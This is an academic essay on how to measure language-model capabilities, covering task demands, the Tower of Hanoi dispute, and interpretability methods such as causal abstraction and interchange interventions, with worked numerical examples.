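Task demands affect younger children more than older ones. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) asked whether these demands also affect weaker models more than stronger ones. They tested 13 models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, all trained only on next-word prediction. They measured each ability with two tests, one more demanding than the other.

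| Ability | More demanding test | Less demanding test |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a pattern of digits | Write the missing digits | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Resisting an intuitive wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and the intuitive answer |
| Predicting the last word of a passage | Answer a question about which word comes next | Read off the word's probability |
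| Recognising the grammatical sentence | Say which of two sentences is more correct | Compare the two sentences' probabilities |

A test can be less demanding without posing an easier problem. Presenting a sum as a story adds a demand unrelated to arithmetic, so removing the story makes the test less demanding but leaves the sum unchanged. Using smaller numbers makes the sum itself easier.

The gap between the two kinds of test shrank as models grew. This trend was statistically significant for every ability except resisting intuitive answers, though only narrowly for grammar (*p* = 0.046). In a typical item testing resistance to intuitive answers, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive price for the coat is $3, but the right one is $1.50. Larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer even when they only had to rank the two,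 so the less demanding test did not reveal a hidden ability here. Hu and Frank also followed one model through ten stages of training and found that its abilities showed up earlier on the less demanding tests. The point at which an ability seems to emerge therefore depends partly on the test.

A further objection to the grammar result is that a probability measures how likely a sentence is, not whether it is correct, a distinction Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*. For example, "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a likely mistake, while a sentence with several nested clauses is correct but unlikely. Comparing two nearly identical sentences reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The less demanding test may therefore not be the purer measure of grammar, even though it is the purer measure of prediction.

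Unequal preparation can also mislead. In 2022, Lakretz and colleagues tested whether transformers could match verbs to subjects in nested clauses. The models were nearly perfect on short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are rusty." When a phrase separated the inner subject from its verb, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are rusty," the models fell below chance and people did better. But the people had been given instructions, training and feedback, and the models only the sentences.

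Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with two or eight example sentences in the prompt. According to *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026), the larger of his two models then did better than people on almost all the nested structures, and both models improved with eight examples. Millière and Rathkopf add that the models did well even on sentences nested more deeply than any the people had been given. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) identifies another weakness in earlier tests: they seldom varied the depth of nesting systematically while also controlling for the sentences' plausibility. Without that control, a model can get "the cat that the dog chased" right just because dogs usually chase cats.

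These experiments used models that are now old, but the distinction between competence and performance is still current. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) has a section on it.

### What it means for a model to "try"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) find it too generous to say that a model has an ability whenever it succeeds reliably under some conditions, however favourable, which they think is how most researchers understand ability. A model given the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" gives the correct sum without showing that it can add. Someone who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries can sort them perfectly without being able to detect a forgery.

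They therefore add a condition. A model can do a task if, under some set of background conditions, such as a particular prompt and way of sampling its output, it reliably succeeds across questions when its output is best explained as directed at the task. As shorthand, they say that the model "tries" when its output is best explained this way, without claiming that it has intentions.

An output counts as an attempt at a task if it changes when the prompt changes in a way that matters to the task, and stays the same under other changes. Suppose a model answers 57 when asked for 23 + 34. If it is adding, asking for 24 + 34 should produce a new answer, and "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should still produce 57. A prompt that dictates 57 fails the first condition. A prompt that asks for a random number between 50 and 60 fails the second, even when the model happens to output 57. The output doesn't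 have to be correct, so a model can attempt to add and get the sum wrong.

The researcher asks the model many questions under several sets of conditions and discards every output that fails a test chosen in advance. The model has the ability if, under at least one set of conditions, its remaining outputs reliably succeed.

The analysis separates effects that a plain accuracy score runs together. Examples in a prompt make a model more likely to try the intended task, while asking for step-by-step reasoning makes a try more likely to succeed. Training on human preferences mostly leaves a model able to write hate speech but makes it try far less often, which would explain why adversarial prompts can bring the behaviour back. (If such training worked perfectly, we would want to say that the ability had gone. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that their definition might not deliver that verdict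 unless they amend it.)

The filter can also make a system look more capable than it is. Suppose swapping the adder's two inputs counts as a change that doesn't matter. For 200 of its 300 mistakes, the network gets the swapped pair right, and for the other 100 it gives the same wrong answer in both orders. The filter then discards 400 outputs, 200 right and 200 wrong. Only 100 mistakes remain among 9,600 outputs, so measured accuracy rises from 97 to 99 per cent although the network hasn't changed. That is fair if the 200 mistakes were slips, but the filter would give the same result if the network's method worked in only one order. Harding and Sharadin do advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of questions. They also accept that checks on outputs cannot distinguish two processes that always give the same answers.

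### Whether more time would change the answer

Ziv and colleagues reject the idea that language models have a human-like split between competence and performance. Like Chomsky, they attribute people's trouble with nested clauses to limited memory. The trouble grows with each level of nesting and eases when the innermost noun is a pronoun. An ungrammatical sentence such as "John ate apple the", by contrast, is plainly bad rather than hard to follow. But Ziv and colleagues see no reason to think that more time or memory would change how a language model handles nested clauses. If they are right, nothing in the model corresponds to the memory limit that excuses human errors.

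This is plausible for a model that has to answer at once, because waiting longer gives it no more computation. But a few examples in the prompt changed the answers of Lampinen's models on this kind of sentence. Conditions outside a model can therefore hide what it can do, even if time and memory are not among them.

Reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of intermediate steps before answering, weaken the argument further. Muennighoff and colleagues found that letting a model write more of these steps improved its results on difficult mathematics and science questions. More computation does change such a model's answers, so a failure when the model is allowed only a few steps is poor evidence that it lacks the ability.

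But Ziv and colleagues ask whether language models explain human language, and a model could have a performance limit quite unlike ours. In the earlier tests, o1 needed more text for rarer versions of a task, which is not how an overloaded working memory behaves. A direct test would give one model the same nested sentences with different allowances of reasoning text. If its limit resembles the human one, it should make more errors as nesting deepens when the allowance is small, and fewer errors when the allowance is large or the innermost clause contains a pronoun. It should also keep rejecting "John ate apple the" however long it reasons.

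### The Tower of Hanoi

In 2025 researchers disagreed over a case in which more computation did not seem to help. It involved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

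Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave this and three other puzzles to reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) that the models solved small puzzles but failed completely on large ones. Near the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Including the solution procedure in the prompt did not help. The group concluded that the models had a basic limit in reasoning.

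Alex Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, attributed the failures to the test. The Apple researchers had asked for every move, and models sometimes stopped and wrote that the full list would be too long. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program that would generate the moves for fifteen disks, several models wrote one that worked. He also noted that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no answer could have counted as a success.

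If each move takes ten tokens to write, a 64,000-token allowance is enough for twelve disks but not for thirteen. Models were already failing at ten disks, which need only about 10,000 tokens, so the output limit cannot be the whole explanation. Occasional slips explain the failures better. A model that gets each move right with probability 0.999 completes 255 moves (eight disks) without error 77 per cent of the time, 1,023 moves 36 per cent of the time, and 32,767 moves almost never. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly even if the model's ability stays the same. Lawsen's programs are weaker evidence than they look, because textbooks often print the solution as a few lines of code, and reproducing those lines is a different task from carrying them out.

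Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested the output explanation more directly in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025) by letting models solve Tower of Hanoi in shorter stages. The models still had trouble at around eight disks. The reply was right about river crossing, since models easily solved large puzzles once the researchers removed the impossible ones. The test had therefore created the river crossing failure, but the Tower of Hanoi failure was at least partly real.

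That November, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. A model working alone would need an error rate of about one in 1.5 million moves to have an even chance of this. Their system asked a small language model for one move at a time, gave it the rule for choosing each move, and took a vote among repeated answers. The result supports the view that accumulated slips are a large part of the trouble, but it doesn't show that the model could have kept to a plan by itself, because the designers had supplied the plan. Newer models that can run code can finish the puzzle by writing a program, which is what a user would want but tells us little about the original question.

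### What a model can do and what it does

Sampling a model repeatedly can measure whether it succeeds at least once or every time. If each of *k* tries succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, and the chance of succeeding every time is *p*ᵏ. With *p* = 0.6 and eight tries, these are 0.999 and 0.017. The first figure is closer to what the model can do, and the second to what a user can rely on. Harding and Sharadin note that the right threshold depends on the ability, since a single success at something harmful may be cause for concern.

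| System | Average success | At least one of eight | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every question | 0.60 | 0.999 | 0.017 |
| Always right on 60% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Guesses among four options | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.00002 |

One success in eight tries cannot establish an ability, because the guesser can get that by chance. The other two systems have the same average but need different explanations. Scattered errors fit an ability that sometimes fails, while repeated errors on the same questions suggest a missing ability. Splitting error into bias and variance makes this distinction more exact. Repeating a question doesn't help with a system like the adder, which gives the same answer every time, so the researcher has to vary the question instead.

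A model's scores can also vary widely between tasks. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, measure this unevenness against human performance. For each task, they subtract the human average from the model's score, divide by the human standard deviation, and cap the result at, for example, 3 in either direction. The model's jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results across tasks, so a model that beats people by the same margin on every task scores 0.

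They illustrate the method with only two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on visual puzzles, for an index of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tasks, at 2.29 and 0.47 above the average, and its performance was more even, with an index of 0.91.

A low score in such a profile shows only how the model performed. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done badly on the visual puzzles because it lacked an ability they require, or because of the form in which it received them. Morris and colleagues also expect users to find a different profile from the one in benchmarks, because some users don't know how to prompt a model well and some benchmarks don't resemble real work.

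### Evidence for an excuse

The risk that Millière and Buckner described applies here, since anyone determined to keep the claim that a model adds could blame each new mistake on the prompt, the output limit or some interfering mechanism. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, argue that a failure shows a missing ability only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having the ability. This guards against concluding too quickly that a model lacks an ability, but it also requires the alternative explanation to be good, not merely possible.

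Their example is a model that miscounts the r's in "strawberry". The model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. They compare the error to a failure of perception. This explanation can be tested. If tokens are to blame, putting spaces between the letters should help, and the model should count other things well when each arrives as a separate token. If it still miscounts, either something else is interfering or the model lacks the ability. Similarly, if the output limit explained the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, they should have begun where the space ran out, but they began earlier.

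A test that removes an obstacle to performance must not also teach the model the ability being tested. Eight examples of nested sentences in a prompt may show a model what the task is, or they may teach it something about nesting. If the model also succeeds on sentences nested more deeply than the examples, that would favour the first explanation. Similarly, Harding and Sharadin hold that if a very small amount of further training brings out a behaviour, the model probably had the ability already, and that the amount required could measure how hard the ability is to elicit.

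Researchers should also excuse errors by people and machines on the same grounds. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses what Cameron Buckner named anthropofabulation, the tendency to judge other minds against an inflated picture of human ability. In tests of grammar, this would mean expecting near-perfect scores from a model while overlooking people's mistakes. A researcher can discount slips for both or count them for both, provided both are tested under matching conditions.

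Evidence from inside a network is harder to explain away. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, holds that an internal state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can use that information, using it makes the relevant behaviour robust, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Suppose researchers find a state in the adder that registers whether the ones column carries, and that altering this state changes the tens digit as expected across thousands of sums. If the state correctly registers a carry for 47 + 58 and the network still returns 95, the fault occurs later in the computation, and more than the network's answers supports the description "it adds, but sometimes loses the carry". If the network registers no carry on any of the 300 pairs, the fault occurs earlier, and it would be wrong to call those mistakes lost carries.

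## Checking whether a network runs an idealised algorithm

If the adder has a state that records the carry, researchers can use it to test whether the network follows the school method. In that method, 46 + 53 involves no carry and gives 99, while 47 + 58 carries a 1 from the units column. Adding that 1 to the tens column of 46 + 53 would give 109. So a network that follows the method should return 109 when researchers replace its carry state for 46 + 53 with the one from 47 + 58. This is an interchange intervention, which replaces an internal value with the value it would have had on a different input. The input being processed (46 + 53) is the base, and the one that supplies the new value (47 + 58) is the source.

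Geiger, Lu and colleagues proposed this kind of test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), partly because a common alternative, probing, is weaker. A probe is a second model trained to read some quantity from a network's activations. They built a small network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. Similarly, a probe might find the carry in the adder even if the adder never uses it.

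### Matching interventions

Causal abstraction extends the test from one state to a whole algorithm. The researcher first writes both the algorithm and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. The variables of the school method are the digits and the carry, and those of the network are its units. An intervention fixes some variables at chosen values, overriding their rules, while the rest of the model runs as usual.

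The researcher then needs a map between the two models. It assigns a group of units to each variable of the algorithm and translates the group's activations into values of that variable. Units outside the groups drop out of the account. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require in essence that

τ(Run(*L*, *i*)) = Run(*H*, ω(*i*)).

*L* is the network (the low-level model), *H* is the algorithm (the high-level model) and *i* is an intervention on the network. Run gives the values of all the variables once the model has finished. τ translates the network's values into the algorithm's, and ω translates the intervention into one on the algorithm. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same values as translating the intervention and running the algorithm with it.

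If this holds for every intervention the map covers, the algorithm is an exact causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any such map ignores some units, merges others into groups, and treats different activations as the same value. These steps only leave out detail, so an exact causal abstraction contains no falsehood, and the algorithm is an idealisation only when it matches the network incompletely.

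### Two pairs and one relation

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task from comparative psychology. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether both pairs show the same relation. They do if the two objects match in both pairs or in neither. Two-year-olds and chimpanzees can succeed with some help from symbols, but pigeons have not. Some researchers argued that the task needs a symbolic system and that neural networks would not generalise properly on it.

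The obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair, then compares the two results. Suppose the four objects, *A*₁ to *A*₄, are each either 0 or 1. The variable *B*₁ is 1 if *A*₁ = *A*₂ and 0 if not, and *B*₂ is defined the same way for *A*₃ and *A*₄. The output *C* is 1 if *B*₁ = *B*₂, meaning that the relation is the same in both pairs. For the input 1, 0, 0, 1, neither pair matches, so *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 0 and *C* is 1.

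A small hand-made network does the same task with two rows of four units. Its inputs are *x*₁ to *x*₄, and max(0, *n*) turns negative numbers into 0. The first row is

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), *h*₃ = max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), *h*₄ = max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

The second row is

*k*₁ = max(0, *h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄), *k*₂ = max(0, *h*₃ + *h*₄ − *h*₁ − *h*₂), *k*₃ = *h*₁ + *h*₂, *k*₄ = *h*₃ + *h*₄,

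and the output is

*y* = max(0, *k*₁ + *k*₂ − 0.99*k*₃ − 0.99*k*₄).

The sum *h*₁ + *h*₂ is the gap between the first two inputs, and *h*₃ + *h*₄ is the gap between the last two. When each input is 0 or 1, *y* is positive exactly when one pair matches and the other does not, so *y* = 0 means "same relation".

| Input | First row | Second row | *y* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Same relation (both match) |
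| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | Same relation (neither matches) |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | Different relations |
| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | Different relations |

For these inputs, *k*₁ + *k*₂ would be enough. The terms with 0.99 matter when the objects have other numerical codes. The input 0, 1, 0, 3 has gaps of 1 and 3, so *k*₁ + *k*₂ is 2 even though the objects differ within both pairs. Subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings *y* back to 0. The subtraction can fail when one gap is much larger than the other. With gaps of 1 and 200, the output is 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01, which wrongly indicates different relations.

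To compare the network with the circuit, we map *h*₁ and *h*₂ together to *B*₁, which is 1 when they are equal. We map *h*₃ and *h*₄ to *B*₂ in the same way, and set *C* to 1 when *y* is 0. The mapping leaves out the second row.

Another example swaps the value of *B*₁, with 1, 0, 1, 1 as the base and 0, 0, 1, 0 as the source. In the circuit, *B*₁ takes the value 1 from the source, where the first pair matches. *B*₂ stays at 1 because the second pair of the base matches, so *C* becomes 1. In the network, *h*₁ and *h*₂ change from 1, 0 to the source's 0, 0, while *h*₃ and *h*₄ stay at 0, 0. The second row is then all zeros and *y* = 0, which again means "same relation". Without the swap, the network outputs "different relations" for both inputs, so the new output can't have been copied from either one.

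The 16 inputs give 256 combinations of base and source for *B*₁ and another 256 for *B*₂. Swapping both variables at once, each from its own source, gives 4,096 more. The network matches the circuit on all of these combinations.

The network would not match the algorithm if researchers could set the units to any values. If they set *h*₁ and *h*₂ both to 5, the map would classify this as a match because the values are equal, but the network would add them and compute a gap of 10. No input produces those values, since at least one of the two units is always 0. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that for neural networks it may be more natural to consider only values that arise in practice. Interchange interventions meet this restriction automatically.

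### Scoring an incomplete match

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If someone maps *B*₁ to *h*₁ alone and leaves out *h*₂, the network still gives the correct output for all 16 inputs, but only 176 of the 256 swaps of *B*₁ have the predicted effect, an accuracy of 69 per cent. If the base and the source are always the same input, a swap changes nothing and the measure reduces to behavioural fidelity.

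Interchange intervention accuracy is one version of approximate causal abstraction, which Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues define by three choices: how to score a mismatch, how often to test each intervention, and how to summarise the scores. It scores each output as right or wrong and averages the scores. Other researchers have used the largest mismatch instead, so one bad failure gives the same result as a thousand equally bad ones.

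An exact abstraction has to match the algorithm on every variable, but the accuracy score compares only outputs. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) criticises the score for ignoring the algorithm's variables and mechanisms. The score could mislead in the same-relation circuit, where *C* depends only on whether *B*₁ and *B*₂ agree. A swap that left both wrong would still produce the predicted answer.

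### Looking for variables in a rotated space

In the hand-made network, each variable has its own units. Training rarely produces anything so tidy, because a network can spread one variable over many units and use each unit for several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that returns "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units are

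*h*₁ = 0.94*x*₁ − 0.34*x*₂ and *h*₂ = 0.34*x*₁ + 0.94*x*₂,

and it returns "true" when *h*₁ + *h*₂ exceeds 1.8. This is right for all four inputs.

Suppose a researcher guesses that *h*₁ stores the first input and *h*₂ the second. If so, with 0, 1 as the base and 1, 1 as the source, replacing the base's *h*₁ with the source's should produce "true". But the source's *h*₁ is 0.60 and the base's *h*₂ is 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is too small. The guess fails because each unit holds some of both inputs. The weights rotate the two inputs by 20 degrees, so rotating the activations back by 20 degrees gives one coordinate for each input. Swapping the first of these coordinates always has the predicted effect.

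Distributed alignment search looks for such a rotation automatically. It rotates the activations for the base and the source, replaces some of the base's coordinates with the source's, rotates the result back and runs the rest of the network. It then adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, so that the outputs match the algorithm's as often as possible, using the same kind of gradual optimisation used to train networks.

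The group applied the search to a network trained on the same-relation task, with random vectors as the objects. The network was perfectly accurate, even on vectors it had not seen in training. The group compared three algorithms that also solve the task perfectly. The figures are interchange intervention accuracies in the first hidden layer, and guessing would give about 0.50.

| Intermediate variables in the algorithm | Best rotation | Best groups of units found by direct search |
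|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Which object comes first | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Without a rotation, the researchers would probably have concluded that the network did not use the obvious algorithm. The scores are somewhat inflated, since they are the best of three runs and come from the same data the search used to fit the rotation. But the third algorithm was scored the same way and stayed near chance.

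A perfect score can still mislead about what a state contains. The same group tested BERT, an early language model, on whether one sentence follows from another when a single word differs, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a state that behaved in every test like the judgment that the first word implies the second. But a further search split that state almost perfectly into two parts, one for each word, so BERT was apparently storing both words there rather than a finished judgment about them. In the other network, a search for an object's identity inside the "first pair matches" state scored only 0.51, so that network did seem to have computed the relation itself.

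The search can also find structure that training did not put there. It was tested on untrained networks with random weights, which perform the same-relation task at chance. It found nothing when the hidden layer was small, but scores rose once the layer was far wider than the input. A researcher therefore needs to know how a random network of the same size would score. The restriction to rotations also matters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, unrestricted maps can match any network to any algorithm.

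Rotations will miss some real variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks (which process a sequence one item at a time) that used a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's length to store the symbol's position. They knew of no such case for a causal variable in a large pretrained language model. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to the language model Alpaca by also learning how many coordinates each variable needs. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) used these methods to argue that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, such as the days of the week, with ordinary base-10 addition.

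### A network that is almost right

Large networks seldom match an algorithm perfectly, and a single score gives little idea of what went wrong. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, studied how a small Gemma model answers questions about ten short statements, such as who filled a cup. The hypothesis was that the model keeps track of the position of the statement it needs. It answered over 98 per cent of the questions correctly, but only 24 per cent of pairs of questions passed the interchange test in both directions. The failures followed a pattern. The hypothesis worked mainly for the first three statements and the last, and broke down for the six in between. (*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) handles such cases by using different causal models for different inputs.)

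Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that is a much closer fit. It follows the same-relation circuit except that it treats one mismatched pair as a match. For example, if the first pair is two shapes, each of ten kinds, and the second is two faces, each with one of ten expressions, there are 10,000 possible inputs. On the 100 inputs where the faces are a smile followed by a smirk, the network goes into the state it otherwise has for matching faces, and so gives the wrong answer. If everything else fits, the circuit's behavioural fidelity and interchange intervention accuracy are both 99 per cent.

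A slightly longer algorithm does better, scoring 100 per cent on both measures. It replaces "the faces match" with "the faces match, or they are a smile followed by a smirk". By the definition of causal abstraction, the network runs this algorithm and not the simple one. Geiger, Harding and Icard tentatively suggest why the simple one might still be the better explanation.

One reason to prefer the idealised algorithm is that it is shorter, and preferring short algorithms may lead to better predictions in general. But the exact algorithm isn't always longer. In the hand-made network, deleting the connection from *x*₄ to *h*₄ makes the network treat 0, 1 as a match in the second pair. The original circuit is then right on only 12 of the 16 inputs. The rule that fits exactly is "the second pair counts as a match unless it is 1 followed by 0", which is about as short as the rule it replaces,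 so length is no reason to prefer the idealised algorithm here.

Brevity also has to help predict untested cases. The exact algorithm is better for someone who only wants to describe the 10,000 inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that explainers rarely want only that, since they usually see a small sample and care about what the system will do elsewhere. A random sample of 500 inputs would contain about five with the smile and the smirk. Those five mistakes would also fit the exceptions "any two smiling expressions" and "anything followed by a smirk", and guessing the wrong exception would add new prediction errors, a risk the simple circuit avoids. But if researchers have identified the exception correctly, the longer algorithm predicts just as well on new objects, such as arrows, and better on smirks.

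There is some evidence that algorithms found inside networks help with prediction. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Huang and colleagues (2025) located causal variables in language models and used them to predict the models' behaviour on altered versions of a task, where other methods could fail. For example, if the task is to judge whether a price falls between two numbers, an altered version might give the price in Turkish lira. This evidence is a good reason to look for algorithms inside networks, but it doesn't compare a simple algorithm with a longer one that fits better.

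The second reason is that the simple algorithm may be an ideal that the network approaches as it learns. If a larger system treats the wrong answers about smirks as errors and corrects them, the network should come to match the simple circuit more closely. Geiger, Harding and Icard take this idea from Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, which contrasts it with theories that base a state's content on the system's evolution or past learning.

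This requires a correction process that is still running. A finished network whose weights no longer change isn't being corrected, whatever its training once penalised. The correction must also apply to the smirks and repair the comparison of faces. Further training could instead leave the comparison faulty and make the network memorise the right answers to those 100 inputs. The networks that Wurgaft and colleagues trained did drift from general solutions towards memorised ones, so researchers need to measure which way further training moves the network. They could train it a little longer and repeat the interchange interventions.

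The third reason is that only the simple algorithm lets us explain the wrong answer as a misrepresentation. The natural explanation is that the network represented a smile and a smirk as the same expression, which makes its internal state false. Under the longer algorithm, the state means "the faces match, or they are a smile followed by a smirk", which is true of those faces, so the network makes no internal mistake.

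Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Sober, Shapiro and Roche note in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* that if a state's content only has to correlate positively with the facts, the state can sometimes be wrong. The network's "match" state occurs for 11 of the 100 pairs of faces, and 10 of those match. Its correlation with matching is strong but imperfect, so the state could mean "match" and be wrong about the eleventh pair. But it correlates perfectly with the longer description. Sober and colleagues identify circumstances in which natural selection would favour the simpler content over the disjunction. For a network, training would have to do the same.

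Misrepresentation therefore can't by itself justify preferring the simple algorithm. Anyone who prefers that algorithm because it allows for misrepresentation, and then uses misrepresentation to explain the wrong answers, is arguing in a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard recognise that misrepresentation seems to depend on being able to prioritise a less accurate abstraction, so the priority needs some other justification, such as prediction or correction. The importance of misrepresentation is also disputed. Harding (2023) held that something can represent only if it can also misrepresent, while Yetman leaves this condition off his list because he thinks that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing.

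Even with the simple algorithm as the standard, some errors are not misrepresentations. On gaps of 1 and 200, the hand-made network's first row correctly registers both pairs, and the error arises later, like a lost carry in the adder. The network that confuses smiles with smirks compares the faces incorrectly. An interchange intervention can distinguish these two kinds of error. If researchers copy the second network's face state for a smile and a smirk into its runs on other inputs, it should behave as if the faces in those inputs matched. Copying in the state for an ordinary mismatch should correct its answer on the 100 failed inputs.

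Researchers can run this test only if they keep the inputs that the network gets wrong. Li and colleagues remove them first, to separate failures of the interpretation from failures at the task. Doing so here would remove every input with a smile followed by a smirk, and both algorithms would then score 100 per cent.

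## Measuring the trade-off between simplicity and fidelity

The simple algorithm for comparing faces was right on 99 per cent of inputs, and adding an exception for smirks raised this to 100 per cent. We can decide whether the exception is worth its extra length by using description length, which measures both length and error in bits.

### Counting bits for the adder

Suppose an engineer describes the adder as "it adds" and lists the 300 mistakes. Each entry identifies a pair of numbers and gives the network's answer. Identifying one of 10,000 pairs takes log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3 bits, and giving one of the 199 possible sums (0 to 198) takes log₂ 199 ≈ 7.6 bits, so each exception takes about 21 bits. The full table can list its answers in a fixed order, so it doesn't have to identify the pairs, but it has to include all 10,000 answers.

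| Description of the adder | Bits, apart from stating the rule for addition |
|---|---|
| Table of all 10,000 answers | 76,000 |
| "It adds", with 300 listed exceptions | 6,300 |
| "It adds", with a 200-bit rule that covers 240 exceptions and a list of the other 60 | 1,450 |

The extra rule might specify the digits after which the network drops the carry. A further rule is worth adding only if it takes fewer bits than the exceptions it replaces. With 60 exceptions left, another 200-bit rule has to cover at least ten of them, because listing nine takes only 188 bits. If the rule also predicts mistakes on sums the network gets right, those sums become new exceptions. A rule that covers twelve mistakes and three correct sums therefore shortens the list by only nine exceptions, so the description gets longer.

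This stopping point depends on the code used to list the exceptions. The list above uses more bits than necessary, because it records an order that doesn't matter and allows for exceptions anywhere among the 10,000 pairs, although mistakes occur only among the 4,500 that require a carry. Specifying an unordered set of 300 from those 4,500 takes about 1,600 bits. If every wrong answer is the true sum minus 10, as 95 is for 47 + 58, the engineer can say so once and leave the answers out of the list. "It adds" then takes about 1,600 bits with all its exceptions, and adding the 200-bit rule lowers the total to about 650. The next 200-bit rule would now have to cover about 31 of the remaining 60 exceptions instead of ten. An engineer could reasonably accept a rule that covers 20 exceptions under the first code and reject it under the second, although the network is the same.

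The length of the main rule also depends on the language used to describe it. "Add" is short in languages that already have a word for it. The shortest descriptions of something in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a fixed number of bits, enough to encode a translator between the languages. But for something as small as the adder, that number could easily exceed the 200 bits in dispute.

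### Explaining more inputs or explaining them better

These totals depend only on the adder's answers, so the steps inside a network must be measured separately. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Theodora-Mara Pîslar, Sara Magliacane and Atticus Geiger trained GPT-2 small, which has twelve layers, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. The model got all 1,000 possible sums right, so any correct method of addition has perfect behavioural fidelity. The researchers wanted to know the order in which the model combined the numbers *X*, *Y* and *Z*.

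Each candidate algorithm has one intermediate value, which is a single number, the sum of two numbers or the sum of all three. If a layer stores *X* + *Y*, for example, it holds 6 for the base 4 + 2 + 8 and 12 for the source 3 + 9 + 7. Replacing the base's value with the source's should then change the answer from 14 to 12 + 8 = 20. For every layer, the researchers used distributed alignment search to find 256 rotated coordinates for the intermediate value, and measured interchange intervention accuracy.

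Up to layer 4, the researchers could locate each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not yet added anything. By layer 11, they could locate only the complete sum. In the layers between, the partial sums fitted to some degree, and *X* + *Y* fitted better than *Y* + *Z* or *X* + *Z*. They think this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at the second number it can use the first but not the third.

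The complete sum, however, scored 100 per cent at every layer, including those where the model had not added any numbers. That algorithm goes straight from the inputs to the answer, so it specifies no order of addition that an intervention could contradict. Anyone who chose explanations by fidelity alone would always choose this algorithm, which Pîslar and colleagues call the trivial model.

The partial scores didn't show which inputs each algorithm fitted, so Pîslar and colleagues allowed different algorithms for different inputs. One such hypothesis would be that the model adds *X* and *Y* first when *X* is at most 3, adds *Y* and *Z* first when *X* is 4 to 6, and follows the trivial model otherwise. They define the strength of a hypothesis as

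strength = 1 − (inputs left to the trivial model) / (all inputs).

To find the groups, they tested each algorithm on every pair of inputs in both directions and scored each pair 1, 0.5 or 0. For each algorithm, they started with the inputs that had the most successful pairs and added others as long as the group's average score stayed above a chosen threshold. They matched the largest group to its algorithm and repeated the procedure on the remaining inputs. They assigned the trivial model to any inputs that no algorithm could explain well enough.

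The curve for layer 7 shows the trade-off. At thresholds from 0.9 to 1, combinations of algorithms explained more inputs than any of their members alone, and a combination of all the candidates explained the most. At 0.8, combinations no longer had this advantage.

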